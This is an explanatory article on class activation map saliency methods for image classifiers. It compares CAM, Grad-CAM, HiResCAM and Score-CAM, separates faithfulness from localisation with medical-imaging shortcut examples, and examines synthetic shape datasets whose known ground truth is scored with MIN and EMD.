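# Resolution and faithfulness in class activation maps, measured with MIN and EMD

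## Saliency maps and the two things they can get right

A saliency map is a picture that explains a decision by an image classifier, a program that takes in a photograph or a scan and returns a label such as "cat" or "pneumonia". The picture is made from an array with one number for each pixel of the image, which represents how much that pixel mattered to the classifier's output. Software usually displays the array as a heat map laid over the image.

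Class activation maps (CAMs) are among the most widely used saliency maps. They tend to be broad, smooth blobs, and researchers have spent about a decade trying to sharpen them. Researchers have also devised scores to judge whether one map is better than another, including MIN and EMD, which compare a map with a correct answer known in advance. To understand the maps or the scores, a reader needs to know roughly how the classifier works and what "better" could mean.

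### From pixels to a class score

Most of the classifiers in this research are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each do some simple arithmetic. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, and a filter is a small grid of weights, often 3×3. The network slides the filter across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter. Laid out by position, these sums form a feature map, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 of them. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps instead of the pixels. Nobody writes the weights by hand: training adjusts them over a large set of labelled images. (An interactive tool that Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020)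 present in *CNN Explainer* animates each of these steps in a web browser.)

Stacked filters can respond to complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced strong responses in a trained network back to the image patterns that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses.

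The grids shrink because some layers move their filters two positions at a time, and pooling layers keep one number, often the largest, from each small neighbourhood. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet networks, which reduce an image of 224×224 pixels to a grid of 112×112, then 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7. Each cell in the final grid corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels. Meanwhile, the number of feature maps grows from 64 in the first layer to 2,048 in the last stage of the 50-layer version. The final maps hold detailed information about what is in the image but only rough information about where it is.

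In the last step, the network averages each 7×7 feature map down to a single number. It then computes a score for each class by multiplying these numbers by that class's weights and adding the results. The softmax function turns the scores for all 1,000 classes into probabilities that add up to one.

### Blobs, speckle and patches

A class score doesn't show which pixels produced it, so an explanation method has to identify them afterwards. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) sort the common methods into three families.

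Class activation methods take the feature maps from a late layer of the network, add them up with more weight on those that matter more for the class in question, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. If the layer has a 7×7 grid, the method stretches 49 numbers over the 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image, which is why the map looks like a blob. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the technique in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, and a later variant, Grad-CAM, made it usable with ordinary convolutional networks.

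Backpropagation methods pass the class score backwards through every layer to the input. The simplest, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), gives each pixel the size of the gradient there, which measures how strongly the score would react to a tiny change in that pixel. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use different rules for the backward pass. All of these maps have as many independent values as the image has pixels, and they often look speckled, with strong and weak values side by side.

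Occlusion methods hide part of the image, run the classifier again and measure how the output changes, without using the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus did this by sliding a grey square over photographs. In one, the network classified the image as a Pomeranian until the square covered the dog's face. The most probable label then became "tennis ball", because there was also a ball in the picture. LIME, SHAP and RISE are later occlusion methods. Their maps can look patchy because these methods often hide a whole square or a cluster of similar pixels at once and give that region a single colour on the map.

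A few methods mix the families. Different methods can produce quite different saliency maps for the same decision by the same network. At most one of two conflicting maps can be right, but a map can be right in two senses.

### The cross in the corner

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well a saliency map agrees with what the classifier used. Localisation is how well the map agrees with a region someone has marked, such as a box around a dog or a radiologist's outline of a tumour, whether or not the classifier used that region.

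An example adapted from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a hospital trains a network to find tumours in X-rays, and every training image with a tumour happens to have a small cross in the bottom corner. The cross predicts the label perfectly and is much easier to detect than a tumour, so the network learns to detect the cross. Suppose we then draw two maps for one X-ray with a tumour, one marking the cross and the other marking the tumour.

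Almost any doctor would prefer the map that marks the tumour, which localises it perfectly but doesn't show what the model used. The map that marks the cross is completely faithful to the model, with almost no localisation of the tumour. The hospital needs this second map because it would reveal that the network will miss a tumour when there is no cross. Domeniconi and colleagues use the example to argue against relying on people's opinions of a map, since a user who expects to see the tumour will rate the faithful map lower.

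Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At one of them, Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A program given only which of these two an image came from would score 0.861 at detecting pneumonia, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital, which it did almost without error, and drew 7×7 activation maps to see how. On individual images, the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. A network trained to detect pneumonia could use the same cue. The one that the researchers trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on new images from those two and 0.815 on images from the third.

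A 7×7 map was fine enough to expose the token in that study because the token was in the corner of the image, far from the lungs. But the token was not the only clue. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 grid cells each held enough evidence to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A faithful map of that network should be broad, because the evidence was spread over most of the image.

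*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found the same problem in recent systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which relied on confounding factors instead of the disease and failed in new hospitals. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a Grad-CAM map showed a COVID-19 classifier relying heavily on the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side.

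Coarse maps may sometimes miss shortcuts. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that, for another COVID-19 classifier, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions such as the lower lungs. The finer-grained gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which the researchers call possible shortcuts. Looking at the two maps is not enough to tell whether the finer one revealed something the coarse one hid or just showed speckle that happened to fall on objects with sharp edges.

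### Why people confuse the two

Part of the reason is historical. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and they entered their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where the task is to draw a box around the object. Zhou and colleagues also made localisation central to their paper. Their best entry, from a network trained without boxes, got 37.1% of test images wrong, close to the 34.2% of an older network trained with them. This is an impressive result for finding objects, but it is evidence about explanations only if the classifier was using the object, which the contest could not test.

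Later work has measured both properties on the same networks. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients to distinguish three kinds of tumour. They trained a second network with an extra objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for moving with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The second network's maps located the tumours better. Their brightest pixel fell inside the radiologists' outline 36% of the time, compared with 27% for the first network, and the share of the map's total inside the outline rose from 11% to 18%.

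The second network localised better, but its results on Akter and colleagues' three tests of faithfulness were mixed. It did better on one (0.78 against 0.73), worse on another (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better) and the same on the third. This is one dataset and one random seed, so localisation and faithfulness may sometimes improve together, but the result is enough to show that a gain in one is poor evidence for a gain in the other.

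In the same study, both networks identified pituitary tumours with more than 94% accuracy, but the brightest pixel in the map landed on the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier research on this collection of scans had found that the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside it, so a map that misses the tumour may well be correct about what the network used. Localisation scores alone cannot distinguish a bad map from a good map of a network that uses the wrong evidence.

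Human judgement has the same weakness. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) recorded where people looked when classifying images and when explaining the classification, and treated the recordings as saliency maps. These scored lower on faithfulness than Grad-CAM, which suggests that the people and the networks used different features.

### Scoring a map without the answer

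In principle, localisation is easy to score. A person outlines the object, and a program compares the map with the outline. Faithfulness can't be scored this way because nobody knows the correct map for a real image. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a bird species whose photographs all show it in trees. The network may be using the branches as well as the bird, so an outline of the bird isn't necessarily the correct map. The reason for making a map is to find out whether the network uses the branches.

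One of two ways around this is to construct images in which only certain pixels can predict the label. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted geometric shapes onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and used the same backgrounds for every class, so the background carries no information about the label. A network that gets about 99% of the labels right must therefore be using the shape. The shape becomes the ground-truth map, and a score such as MIN or EMD can measure how close a saliency map comes to it. But coloured shapes are very different from X-rays, and a method that does well on these images may not do well on X-rays.

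The other way to test faithfulness is to disturb the input, which can be done with real images. If a map is faithful, blanking out the pixels it ranks highest should make the class score drop quickly, and putting them back should restore it. But a photograph with holes in it resembles nothing in the training set, so the score may drop because of the holes and not because the missing pixels mattered. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues consider such tests unreliable for this reason.

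### Coarse and sharp

A sharp map can look better informed than a coarse one without being more faithful. For the network that relies on the cross in the corner, a 7×7 map could mark only that corner. It would be right about the evidence and imprecise only about its edges. A gradient map might trace the two strokes of the cross exactly, or it might scatter bright pixels along every rib. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on CAM methods, warns that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful.

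The published scores disagree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared thirteen methods on constructed images and found backpropagation methods more faithful than class activation methods, though noisier. *F-Fidelity* (2024) scores maps by altering the input, and Grad-CAM scored higher than the plain gradient on its example images. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), deleting pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them lowered a sign-language network's predicted probability about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. Random order is a weak baseline, but Grad-CAM beat it with a grid of only 14×14, which is too coarse to separate adjacent fingers.

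Whether that coarseness matters also depends on the task. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist judging whether a mole's border is irregular, who can't use a blob covering the whole mole even if every part of it is accurate.

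## How a class activation map is made and where it loses detail

Every class activation map is a weighted sum of feature maps, usually those of the last convolutional layer. Eshghi and colleagues write the common form of these methods as one formula:

L(x, y) = h( α₁A₁(x, y) + α₂A₂(x, y) + … + αₖAₖ(x, y) )

Here A₁ to Aₖ are the feature maps, (x, y) is a grid cell, each α is the weight of one feature map for the chosen class, and h is usually ReLU. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

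### The original map

The method of Zhou and colleagues, which is the one called simply CAM, needs a network with the same ending as a ResNet: average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, and then one linear layer, which applies the class's weights w₁ to wₖ. Both steps consist only of multiplication and addition, so their order makes no difference. Weighting the feature maps first and averaging afterwards gives the same score:

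M(x, y) = w₁A₁(x, y) + w₂A₂(x, y) + … + wₖAₖ(x, y)

score = average of M over all grid cells + bias

M is the class activation map. On a 7×7 grid, each cell contributes one forty-ninth of its value to the score, and the 49 contributions add up to the score minus the bias. Setting every feature map to zero in one cell would change the score by exactly that cell's contribution. The last layer adds a constant bias for each class regardless of the image, so the bias has no position on the map. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

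*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook, points out that a programmer can build the network in the second order from the start, so that it computes a 7×7 map for each of the 1,000 classes and then averages each map to get the class's score. The network gives the same answers as before, and the map that explains each answer is now computed as a step of the classification.

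This is a strong kind of faithfulness, but it holds only for whole cells. If a cell's 32×32-pixel block covers a dog's ear and part of the fence behind it, the map has one number for both.

The sum also hides which patterns mattered. In a ResNet-50, it reduces the 2,048 numbers at each cell, one from each feature map, to a single number. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph that a network labels "tiger cat". The coarse map shows clearly where the cat is, but not why the network chose that kind of cat, such as whether the stripes were decisive.

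CAM explains one class's score, which does not always explain the model's decision. The softmax function depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 3 to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A patch of fur that did this would be bright on the map for "tiger cat" even though it did not help that label win. Finer-CAM, one of the methods that Eshghi and colleagues review, addresses this problem by explaining why one class scored higher than a similar one.

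Zhou and colleagues removed some of the last layers from GoogLeNet, which enlarged its final grid from 7×7 to 14×14, and retrained it. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, with five guesses allowed per image, the error rate fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. The shortened network was slightly worse at naming the object (13.2% wrong, against 11.3%). They attributed the better boxes to the finer grid, but they had also added a new convolutional layer, so the grid was not the only change.

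That result is about localisation. Both versions of GoogLeNet end in average pooling and one linear layer, so each map divides its network's score exactly among its cells. The 14×14 map has four times as many cells as the 7×7 map, but cell by cell it is no more faithful to its network than the 7×7 map is to its own.

### One weight for a whole feature map

Many networks end differently. VGG-16, a popular network from 2014, flattens its last feature maps into one long list of numbers and passes it through several fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight. The same feature can therefore raise the score when it appears in one part of the image and lower it when it appears in another. Drawing a CAM for such a network requires replacing its last layers and retraining it. For VGG-16, this raised the share of images for which the top prediction was wrong from 30.4% to 33.4%.

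Grad-CAM avoids the retraining. It uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each value in a feature map instead of each pixel. There is one gradient for every cell, and Grad-CAM averages them to get a single weight for the feature map:

αₖ = average over all cells of ∂score / ∂Aₖ(x, y)

If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, all the gradients in a feature map are equal, so averaging them changes nothing and Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM. Cai (2025) also proves in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that the averaged and unaveraged versions agree at the layer just before the pooling. Many published Grad-CAM maps of ResNets are therefore also CAMs, with the same exact sum. The guarantee no longer holds when the gradients vary from cell to cell, as they can in VGG-16 or in a shallower layer of a ResNet.

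Grad-CAM++ changes how the gradients combine into one weight per feature map. It discards the negative gradients, multiplies each of the others by its own coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients depend on second and third derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Calculating these directly takes a lot of computation, so the method uses squares and cubes of the gradient instead. Cai notes that this shortcut is valid only if the score passes through an exponential function.

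Score-CAM weights the feature maps without using gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask that leaves visible only the regions where the feature map is strong. It then runs the classifier on the masked image. The class scores from these runs, after a softmax, become the weights. This takes one run per feature map, or 2,048 runs for the last layer of a ResNet-50. Cai describes gradient-free methods as typically hundreds of times slower than those that use gradients.

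Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, like Grad-CAM, apply the same weight to every position in a feature map, though they may well choose better weights. If the network treats the positions differently, no single weight can be right for all of them.

### A worked example

The smallest case that shows the problem has one four-cell feature map, which feeds directly into a final layer with one weight per cell and no bias.

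| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the final layer | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top left cell raises the score by 8 and the top right cell lowers it by 4, so the score is 4. In this network the gradients equal the weights, so Grad-CAM averages 4, −2, 0 and 0 to get 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that. The two top cells come out equally bright, and a user would conclude that they supported the class equally, even though the top right cell was evidence against it.

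Grad-CAM's map would be correct for a different network with a weight of 0.5 in every cell, which would give this image a score of 2. Using more cells wouldn't fix this. Even on a 200×200 grid, a map made with a single averaged weight could still mark cells that had lowered the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020) explain in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that multiplying a feature map by one number keeps its pattern of strong and weak cells, or reverses it if the number is negative. The result does not show any other difference in how the network treats the cells.

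### HiResCAM

The remedy that Draelos and Carin propose is to skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient and then adds up the results over all the feature maps:

H(x, y) = Σₖ ∂score / ∂Aₖ(x, y) × Aₖ(x, y)

In the example above, this gives 8, −4, 0 and 0, which is the correct row of the table.

If a network consists of convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer, the values in its HiResCAM map for a class add up to the class score minus the bias. The network computes that score by multiplying each activation in the final feature maps by a fixed weight, summing the products, and adding the bias. Each weight is also the gradient of the score with respect to its activation, so HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its gradient, computes the same products and groups them by cell. Average pooling followed by a linear layer is a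 special case in which all the weights for one feature map are equal, so HiResCAM produces the same map as CAM.

The guarantee holds only if the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the user takes the map from the last convolutional layer. VGG-16 fails the first condition because it has several fully connected layers with ReLU steps between them. Draelos and Carin say that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for such networks. They recommend that people who need a trustworthy explanation use CAM or HiResCAM with a network that meets the conditions.

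They tested the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines of 20 kinds of object. They modified two networks, a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, to end in one fully connected layer without average pooling, because with pooling the two methods would have produced identical maps. They then measured the distance between each map and the true contributions of the cells. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, because it computes the true contributions. Grad-CAM's was above zero for every class in both networks, ranging from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. Without a baseline such as a random map, it is hard to say how bad a distance of 3.03 is.

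They also compared the maps with the outlines of the objects, and Grad-CAM did slightly better overall. On the ResNet, its overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, the figures were 29.4% and 28.9%. They then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps and collected five answers to each of three questions about every pair. For dogs, the workers judged the Grad-CAM region to be bigger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM region 14% of the time. Workers more often judged Grad-CAM's region to be bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder in all 20, and better focused on the object in 18.

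So the less faithful method made the maps that people would probably prefer. Networks tend to rely on small, distinctive parts of an object, and a method that spreads the colour outwards covers more of the object by accident. The spreading can also mislead, as in two chest CT scans that Draelos and Carin show, where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs as evidence for a lung abnormality and Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

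### A network with a blind strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct map is known. They trained a version of VGG-16 with a 14×14 final grid, and fixed at zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of the grid to the rest of the network. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the score. The network still classified images reasonably well, with the right label among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

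They then made 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the blind strip. They measured each map's strength (the square root of the sum of its squared values) inside the strip relative to that of the whole map. On a scale of 0 to 100, Score-CAM scored 19.9, Grad-CAM 22.7 and Grad-CAM++ 28.8. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49, so these methods favoured the visible part, but all of them still highlighted an animal that couldn't have influenced the network. The results on 100 more realistic images from an image generator were almost the same.

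HiResCAM scored 0.0 on both sets. Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't cover this network, which has more than one fully connected layer, but the gradient is zero in every disconnected cell, so its product with the activation is zero too. The test shows that HiResCAM avoids one definite error, but not that it divides the score correctly among the cells that matter.

Cai points out that the gradients in a deep network can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps reliably keep the layout of the image. This is an argument for averaging the gradients over many cells, which may cancel some of the noise. The argument doesn't apply where the proof holds, because the gradients there are the network's own weights. For a network like VGG-16, noisy or near-zero gradients are a reasonable worry, and we can only find out by experiment which method is better.

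Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, arrived at the same cell-by-cell formula as HiResCAM in a different way. When they blurred the unaveraged map with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 20 pixels), the result looked much like a Grad-CAM map. So in a network like VGG-16, the map's broad, round shape comes from both the averaging and the small grid.

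### Coarseness and unfaithfulness have separate causes

A map is coarse when the layer that supplies it has few cells. The averaging fault occurs when the network weights those cells differently. Despite its name, HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping) corrects only the map's values, and its grid is the same size as Grad-CAM's at the same layer.

A user can therefore learn something about a map's faithfulness before looking at it, by checking the network's final layers. On a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at the last layer has only 49 cells, which together account for the whole score apart from the bias. On VGG-16 it has 196 cells, but some of the bright ones may have lowered the score or had no effect on it, so there is more reason to consider the coarser ResNet-50 map faithful.

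### From a grid to a picture

Few users ever look at the grid of numbers. They look at a picture, and three more steps separate the two.

The first is ReLU, applied here to the map itself. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only the features that support the class, and negative regions probably belong to other objects in the image. They also found that the maps localised objects less well without it. But ReLU makes the map less faithful. In the example with four cells, the correct contributions of 8, −4, 0 and 0 become 8, 0, 0 and 0. They no longer add up to the score of 4, and a cell that counted against the class looks the same as a cell that did nothing.

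Next the software rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1, so that it can turn them into colours. Mucsányi and colleagues describe two common ways to do this:

max scaling: max(0, M) / M_max

min–max scaling: (M − M_min) / (M_max − M_min)

Max scaling turns the values 8, −4, 0 and 0 into 1, 0, 0 and 0. Min–max scaling turns them into 1, 0, 0.33 and 0.33, so the two cells that contributed nothing get a third of the full colour and look like weak evidence. Max scaling already removes negative values, so the purpose of Grad-CAM's ReLU is unclear, according to the textbook.

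Both kinds of scaling also discard the absolute size of the contributions. The brightest cell is the same red whether it added 8 to the score or 0.08, so even a class to which the network assigned almost no probability can have a vivid map. One extreme cell can also push all the others into a range of colours too narrow to show the differences between them.

The last step is enlargement. Most software uses bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells' values. On a 7×7 grid, the centres of neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart. If one cell has the value 1 and the next has 0, the pixel values between them fall to 0.75 after 8 pixels, 0.5 after 16 and 0.25 after 24. The interpolation produces this gradual fade, not the network, and the real evidence could have a sharp edge anywhere between the two centres.

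Copying each cell's value across its block would produce a mosaic of 49 squares, which is uglier but shows more accurately how much detail the method provides. Mucsányi and colleagues note that the choice of interpolation changes the map and that no theory justifies any of the usual choices. Kim and colleagues found that bilinear enlargement can also leave cross-shaped and diamond-shaped patterns unrelated to the image.

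### Colour in the wrong place

A cell responds to an area of the image, called its receptive field, that is much larger than the block of pixels underneath it. All of these pictures are drawn as if the cell's value described that block alone. A 3×3 filter in the first layer covers 3×3 pixels. A 3×3 filter in the second layer covers nine positions that each depend on 3×3 pixels, so it covers 5×5 pixels in all. The area grows with every layer, and grows faster after each pooling step.

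In the network with the blind strip, only the top five rows of the 14×14 grid connect to the output, and on the enlarged map those rows cover roughly the top 80 rows of pixels. The connected cells can respond to pixels as far down as row 170, so the blind strip begins at row 171. If the network recognised an animal by its feet in row 150, HiResCAM would have to place that evidence at least 60 rows too high, and its perfect score on the blind strip wouldn't reveal the mistake.

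Most pixels in a receptive field influence the cell only weakly, so the loss of detail in practice is smaller than the field's full size suggests. Kim and colleagues measured each pixel's influence on the last layer of VGG-16, averaged over many images, and found an almost perfect bell shape with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically. A cell's block in that network is 16 pixels wide. If the bell is centred on the block, only about 4% of the influence comes from pixels inside the block, and the rest comes from pixels that belong to other cells on the map.

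Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *On the receptive field misalignment in CAM-based visual explanations*. They distinguished the effective receptive field, which depends on the network and the image, from the implicit one, which depends only on how the software enlarges the map. Their occlusion experiments confirmed that the two don't match. They also designed an attack that uses the mismatch to fool the classifier and distort the map at the same time. By altering a strip only one pixel wide, they could change the map into a completely different shape. These alterations have to be chosen deliberately, so the attack is weak evidence of how far the colour is displaced on ordinary images, but it does show that a tiny area can control colour far away from it.

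The same fault affects explanations outside the CAM family. Prototypical-parts networks classify an image by comparing its regions with typical examples learned in training, and they highlight the regions that matched. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) found that the highlighted region often depends on parts of the image outside it, because these networks also compute the match in a late layer.

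Mucsányi and colleagues are critical of CAM's foundations but think the maps are usually fairly sound. When an object moves across the image, the strong cells move with it, so a cell tends to lie near the pixels that caused its value. They think a map could miss the responsible pixels entirely, but only in rather artificial cases. Still, training doesn't enforce this correspondence, because a classifier receives a correction only for its overall answer, whereas a network that learns to label every pixel receives one for each position. The textbook's clearest example is DeepLab, a network whose receptive fields have gaps like a checkerboard. Its CAMs also have a checkerboard pattern, even when the object is all in one place.

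Kim and colleagues tried to correct the misalignment by spreading each cell's value over the bell-shaped area they had measured. Combined with the cell-by-cell weights, this made their maps visibly wider than Grad-CAM's. They then used each map as a mask that dims the pixels it ranks as unimportant, and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. The average fall was 21.9% with their maps and 46.6% with Grad-CAM's. A wider mask has an advantage in this test because it leaves more of the image visible, so they repeated the test and kept half of the pixels for every method. The falls were then 39.9% with their maps and 47.9% with Grad-CAM's. In this test the blurrier maps kept more of the evidence that the classifier needed, though the result calls for the same caution as any test that alters the image.

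## Building test images whose correct explanation is known

Taimeskhanov and colleagues knew only that the correct map for the network with the blind strip should be blank in that strip. To score a whole map with MIN or EMD, researchers also need to know how much every other region mattered. They can know this for images they construct, because they decide what determines each label.

In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues list 119 works that compare explanations with a reference answer supplied with the dataset. People marked the answer in 69 of them, and the other 50 used synthetic data. Of the two, only synthetic data can test faithfulness, and only if the images allow exactly one way of arriving at the label, which is hard to achieve.

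### Labels made by counting shapes

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, started from an existing test for tables of numbers. Ten years earlier, Cortez and Embrechts had generated rows of four random numbers, labelled each row with a weighted sum of the four, and treated the weights as the correct importance of each number. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues replaced the numbers with counts of shapes. Their procedure has five steps:

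1. A program draws simple shapes of random size at random positions in an image of 128×128 pixels. The shapes never overlap, and there are at most two of each kind.
2. The program counts the shapes of each kind and rescales the counts to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It puts the counts into a formula, called the attribution function, and the result is the image's label.
4. The researchers train a convolutional network to predict the label from the pixels alone, and continue until its predictions are almost always right.
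5. In the ground-truth map, each pixel of a shape gets the weight that the formula gives to that kind of shape. Background pixels get 0.

The simplest of their formulas is

label = 0.55 × c₁ + 0.27 × c₂ + 0.18 × c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the rescaled counts of the three kinds of shape. The weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6, enlarged slightly so that they add up to 1. A second formula replaces each c with sin(πc/2), so the first shape of a kind adds more to the label than the second one does. A third gives a yes-or-no label, which is "yes" if c₁ − 0.5 × c₂ is at least 0.

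For example, an image might contain two circles, one square and no crosses. The maximum count is two, so the rescaled counts are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the weights for circles, squares and crosses are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, the simplest formula gives a label of 0.55 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0 = 0.685, which the network has to predict from the pixels. In the ground-truth map, every pixel of the circles has the value 0.55, and every pixel of the square has the value 0.27.

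The label depends only on the number of shapes, but the map also depends on their size. A circle of 900 pixels and a circle of 100 pixels each add 0.275 to the label, but after unit-mass normalisation the larger one accounts for nine times as much of the map's total. An explanation that gave both circles the same total would match the formula and still get a worse score.

The researchers made two datasets this way, each with 50,000 training images and 2,000 validation images. AIXI-Shape contains circles, squares and crosses of equal brightness. AIXI-Color contains only circles, at three levels of brightness, and the formula counts the circles at each level. The networks' validation accuracy was above 0.93 in every task.

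Miró-Nicolau and colleagues made three more datasets, named TXUXI, for their comparison of thirteen explanation methods. They put the shapes from AIXI-Shape on textured backgrounds, which are closer to real images. The background in TXUXIv1 is a regular pattern of black and white lines, and in TXUXIv2 it is a photograph of wood. Each of these two uses the same background for every image, so a network could memorize it. TXUXIv3 draws its backgrounds from a collection of 5,640 textures, which are much harder to memorize.

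### Checking the ground truth with LIME

A wrong ground-truth map would make good explanation methods look bad, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues checked theirs against LIME, an occlusion method. LIME normally divides an image into patches of similar pixels and hides random selections of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, and uses each patch's coefficient as its importance.

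The researchers removed the randomness from LIME by making it test every combination of visible and hidden shapes. An image has at most two shapes of each of three kinds, or six in total, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

They first applied LIME directly to the formulas, without any network. Across the two datasets and three formulas, the EMD between LIME's maps and the ground truth was between 0.038 and 0.088, where 0 means the maps are identical. For trained networks, it was between 0.068 and 0.086. With the smallest number of combinations, it had been between 0.29 and 0.87.

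This argument looks circular. The researchers chose LIME as a faithful method because its maps came closer to the ground truth as they tried more combinations. They then used the agreement with LIME as evidence for the ground truth. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) had done the reverse, using data generated from known equations to measure LIME's accuracy.

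This reasoning is only partly circular, though. In the test without a network, the predictor is the formula, so we know what it uses. Trying all 64 combinations amounts to removing the shapes and measuring what happens, which is a sound experiment whether or not ordinary LIME is reliable. The low distances are therefore reasonable evidence that the trained networks responded to the right shapes in roughly the right proportions.

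They give no evidence about which pixels of a shape a network used. The altered LIME always hid a whole shape and, like the ground-truth map, gave all of its pixels the same value, so the two were bound to agree within each shape.

The yes-or-no label has a separate problem. If c₁ counts circles and c₂ counts squares, with at most two of each, then c₁ − 0.5 × c₂ is negative only when an image has squares but no circles. Squares therefore make no difference to the label of any image that contains a circle, but a map based on the formula's weights still marks them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues noticed a related effect with LIME, which agreed least with the ground truth on images where hiding every shape left the formula's answer unchanged.

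### What a perfect score says about the network

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that a network which estimates the formula correctly must have learned the formula's weights. This is plausible for the two formulas that produce a number. The counts vary from image to image, so a network that ignored squares, or gave them too much weight, would predict the wrong number for many images.

It is much less clear that the network uses every pixel of a shape. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttributionLab* that a network can identify a square by its whole area, by its straight lines or just by its corners. Networks using any of these three cues would get the same labels right. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models are equally accurate but use different information.

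The difference can have a large effect on the scores. Suppose a network recognises a filled square, 30 pixels wide, entirely by its outline. The square has 900 pixels, and an outline one pixel thick has 116. A faithful map would mark only those 116 pixels, but the ground-truth map spreads its total evenly over all 900, so the overlap between them (MIN) would be just 0.13. A uniform square blob 42 pixels wide, with the same centre, would spill over every side of the square but score 0.51, nearly four times as much as the faithful map.

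An outline is also a difference between the pixels on either side of it. A network that detects edges therefore uses the background next to the shape as well as the shape, but any colour the activation map places on that background counts as an error against the ground-truth map.

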